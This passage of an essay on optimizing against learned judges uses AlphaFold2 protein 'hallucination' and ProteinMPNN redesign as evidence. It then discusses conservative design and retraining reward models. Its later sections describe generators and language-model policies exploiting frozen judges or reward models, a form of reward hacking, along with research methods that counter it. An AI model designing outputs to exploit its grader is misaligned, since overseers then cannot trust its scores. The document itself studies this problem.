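
Protein design has a more independent test than face generation, because a laboratory can make a protein and measure it, while people have to judge whether a picture shows a good face. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and their sequence determines how the chain folds. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score for its prediction.

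In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2 to search for proteins whose copies would lock together in a symmetrical ring. Starting from a random sequence, a program repeatedly changed amino acids and mostly kept the changes that raised a score combining AlphaFold2's confidence with the symmetry of the predicted shape. Within a few hundred steps, it usually found a sequence that AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence would form a ring. The score did not favor sequences like those in nature, so this is the protein counterpart of searching pixel by pixel.

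Wicky and colleagues put genes for 150 of these designs into bacteria. Almost none yielded much soluble protein, and none of the few that were slightly soluble had both the expected assembly and the expected structure. They suspected that the designs were "adversarial sequences", which they compared to the unrealistic images produced by maximizing a classifier's output.

They kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences with new ones from ProteinMPNN, a network that Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues had just developed in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022). The network learned from known protein structures which amino acids tend to occur where. From the positions of a protein's backbone atoms, it fills in the amino acids one by one, in random order, with each choice also based on those already made. It doesn't use AlphaFold2's score. The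 researchers generated 24 to 48 sequences per shape and tested some of those that AlphaFold2 predicted would fold as intended.

| Result | Optimized against AlphaFold2 | Redesigned with ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| High yield of soluble protein | Almost none | 71 |
| Median soluble yield per liter of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Assembly as designed | None with the expected structure too | At least 21 |

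Dauparas and colleagues count 73 soluble proteins instead of 71. In a looser test of size, 50 of the 96 gave results consistent with their designs. Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallize 19 designs and solved the structures of seven. These structures typically differed from the predictions by 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the redesigned group covered only some of the original shapes and had to pass a slightly stricter confidence threshold. ProteinMPNN also corrects errors that don't come from a learned score. Among another set of ring designs, made with the older energy-based program Rosetta, 40% were soluble and none had the right assembly. With ProteinMPNN, 88% were soluble and 27.7% had the right assembly. On a set of nanoparticle designs, however, its overall success rate was similar to that of the earlier Rosetta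 work, which had needed more than a week of manual corrections.

These proteins are the best evidence here that a search with a prior can reach atypical results. The typical ring scored 0.57 for similarity to its closest known relative, on a scale where 1 means identical shapes and values below 0.5 usually mean different folds. The three largest rings whose structures the researchers solved scored between 0.41 and 0.49. The prior, ProteinMPNN, could allow such unusual overall shapes because it chooses each amino acid mainly from its surroundings. Considering more than the nearest 32 to 48 positions brought no improvement. The overall shapes came from the search through AlphaFold2, which used no generative prior.

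AlphaFold2's shape predictions were therefore useful even when the sequences it scored highest failed. It is also useful for filtering candidates that nobody has optimized against it. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) cites a study of proteins designed to bind to a target, in which keeping only the designs that AlphaFold2 predicted with low error raised the success rate 8- to 30-fold. Filtering samples is a mild form of best-of-n, whereas hundreds of optimization steps that build on one another can reach sequences that sampling would never produce. A second predictor would also have given a warning, because RoseTTAFold2 did not confidently predict the shapes of most of the original sequences but did so for almost all the redesigned ones.

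Later work has kept this division of labor. *Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues* applies it to folds found in nature only inside cell membranes. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, which optimizes a binding protein through AlphaFold2 and then uses a version of ProteinMPNN to redesign everything outside the contact surface. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs they tested bound.

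Redesigning a protein's sequence doesn't always make it easy to produce. *Replicating PET Hydrolytic Activity by Positioning Active Sites*, a 2025 attempt to build smaller plastic-degrading enzymes, used ProteinMPNN to redesign sequences because the designed enzymes were hard to produce. The researchers expressed four redesigned sequences, and the yield of one rose markedly, but only to about 2.5 milligrams per liter.

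*RosettaSearch* (2026) adds search back on top of the prior by having a language model propose improvements to ProteinMPNN's sequences. The language model often planned at most 10 substitutions but then wrote a sequence with 15 to 30 or more. Stronger search of this kind could bring back the original problem, and checking predicted structures alone would not detect it.

### Keeping the search where the predictor is reliable

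ProteinMPNN repaired sequences after the search. David Brookes, Hahnbeom Park and Jennifer Listgarten had proposed in 2019 to build the restriction into the search itself. They start with a generative model p(x) of known sequences and a predictor that estimates the probability P(S|x) that sequence x has a desired property S, such as bright fluorescence. They then aim for sequences distributed as:

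p(x|S) ∝ p(x) · P(S|x)

This is the same target as classifier guidance at a scale of 1. If the property is rare, sampling from p(x) will hardly ever find it, so the method trains a second generative model, q(x), in rounds. In each round, it draws sequences from q, weights each one by P(S|x) · p(x)/q(x), and retrains q on the weighted sequences. It starts with an easy version of the property and makes it stricter as the search improves.

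The factor p(x)/q(x) distinguishes this from the retraining Cannell described. If q produces a sequence 1,000 times as often as the original model would, each copy gets a weight of 1/1,000. The search can therefore concentrate on promising sequences while still accounting for how rare they are under the original model.

The predictor's output also can't exceed 1. Suppose the original model gives a plausible sequence a probability of 10^−9 and the predictor gives it a 50% chance of success. A sequence with a probability of 10^−20 and a predicted chance of 100% ends up 50 billion times less likely than the plausible one, whether it is nonsense or brilliant. Gao's objection applies in full here, and the only way to widen the trusted region is to test sequences near its edge and add the results to the data.

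A later method, *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025), aims to find less common molecules that are still realistic. The paper explains that diffusion sampling can produce molecules unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that the model often overestimates their reward. Without a correction, guided molecules had inflated predicted rewards but did much worse on standard estimates of how drug-like they were and how easy they would be to make. The correction keeps the sampling path close to what the diffusion model would produce. The drug-likeness and synthesis estimates are computed, so they are weaker evidence than the protein yields.

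### Retraining the judge

Developers could improve the judge as the generator changes, instead of restricting the generator. The commenter DaemonicSigil predicted that a generator trained against a frozen discriminator would learn to fool it instead of drawing better faces. Gal and colleagues' first attempt was close to that experiment, with CLIP as the frozen judge, and the generator did learn to fool CLIP.

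Cannell's answer was to keep retraining the judge. He thought judging plans might be easier than making them, because networks could recognize pictures better than people could long before any network could generate realistic ones. In response to the worry that correction would come too late, he suggested keeping the system in a simulation, where developers could examine many more plans than they carried out.

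Alex Turner doubted that any grader could withstand an equally capable agent, and didn't think improving both together would help if the agent aims for a high grade. Judging is easier than generating when the generator is honestly trying to do the task, but it may not be when the generator knows how the judge works and designs its proposals to exploit that. The history of image models doesn't settle the question, because the networks that recognized photographs very well also labeled static with confidence.

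GANs show that joint training can work, but they have an unusual advantage. The discriminator gets a correct label for every image at no cost, because each one either is a photograph or came from the generator. If the two sources supply equal numbers of images, the discriminator's best estimate that an image is a photograph is:

p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

The discriminator's estimate is zero for any image of a kind that never occurs in the data, however good the image is. Retraining the discriminator therefore corrects its errors by pulling the generator back toward the data, which is the same trade-off Gao describes. A model meant to reward images better than those in the data needs labels from another source.

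Experiments with language models have found several substitutes for new human ratings. For one of them, in 2025, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to find replies that one reward model rated highly and others did not, then added those replies to the first model's training data as bad examples. Later policies trained against the improved model were less prone to exploit it. This method can't find errors that all the reward models share, and it might teach the first model to reject a good reply that the others underrated.

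Cooper, which Haitao Hong and colleagues introduced the same year, updates the reward model while the policy trains. A program compares the policy's final answers with known solutions. The reward model then trains on correct answers as good examples and on versions altered to give wrong results as bad ones. Cooper gets its new information from the known solutions, so it works only for problems that somebody has already solved or that a program can check. ArtifactReward, the 2026 judge of distorted images, stayed fixed during training, and updating it would require newly labeled images.

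People can also keep rating the policy's latest outputs. Training makes a successful exploit common, so a small sample is often enough to find it. A random sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of containing an exploit that appears in 1% of replies, whereas an exploit that appears in one reply in a million would take a sample of about three million for the same chance. New ratings can therefore catch an exploit while it spreads if the raters recognize it, but this is soon enough only if none of the earlier cases did lasting harm.

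When outputs are unlike anything the raters know, recognizing the good ones is the harder condition to meet. A protein chemist doesn't have to recognize a good sequence, because they can produce the protein in bacteria and measure the yield. The comparable measurement for a business strategy or a long argument may take years, and until then developers can use only people's opinions to correct the judge.
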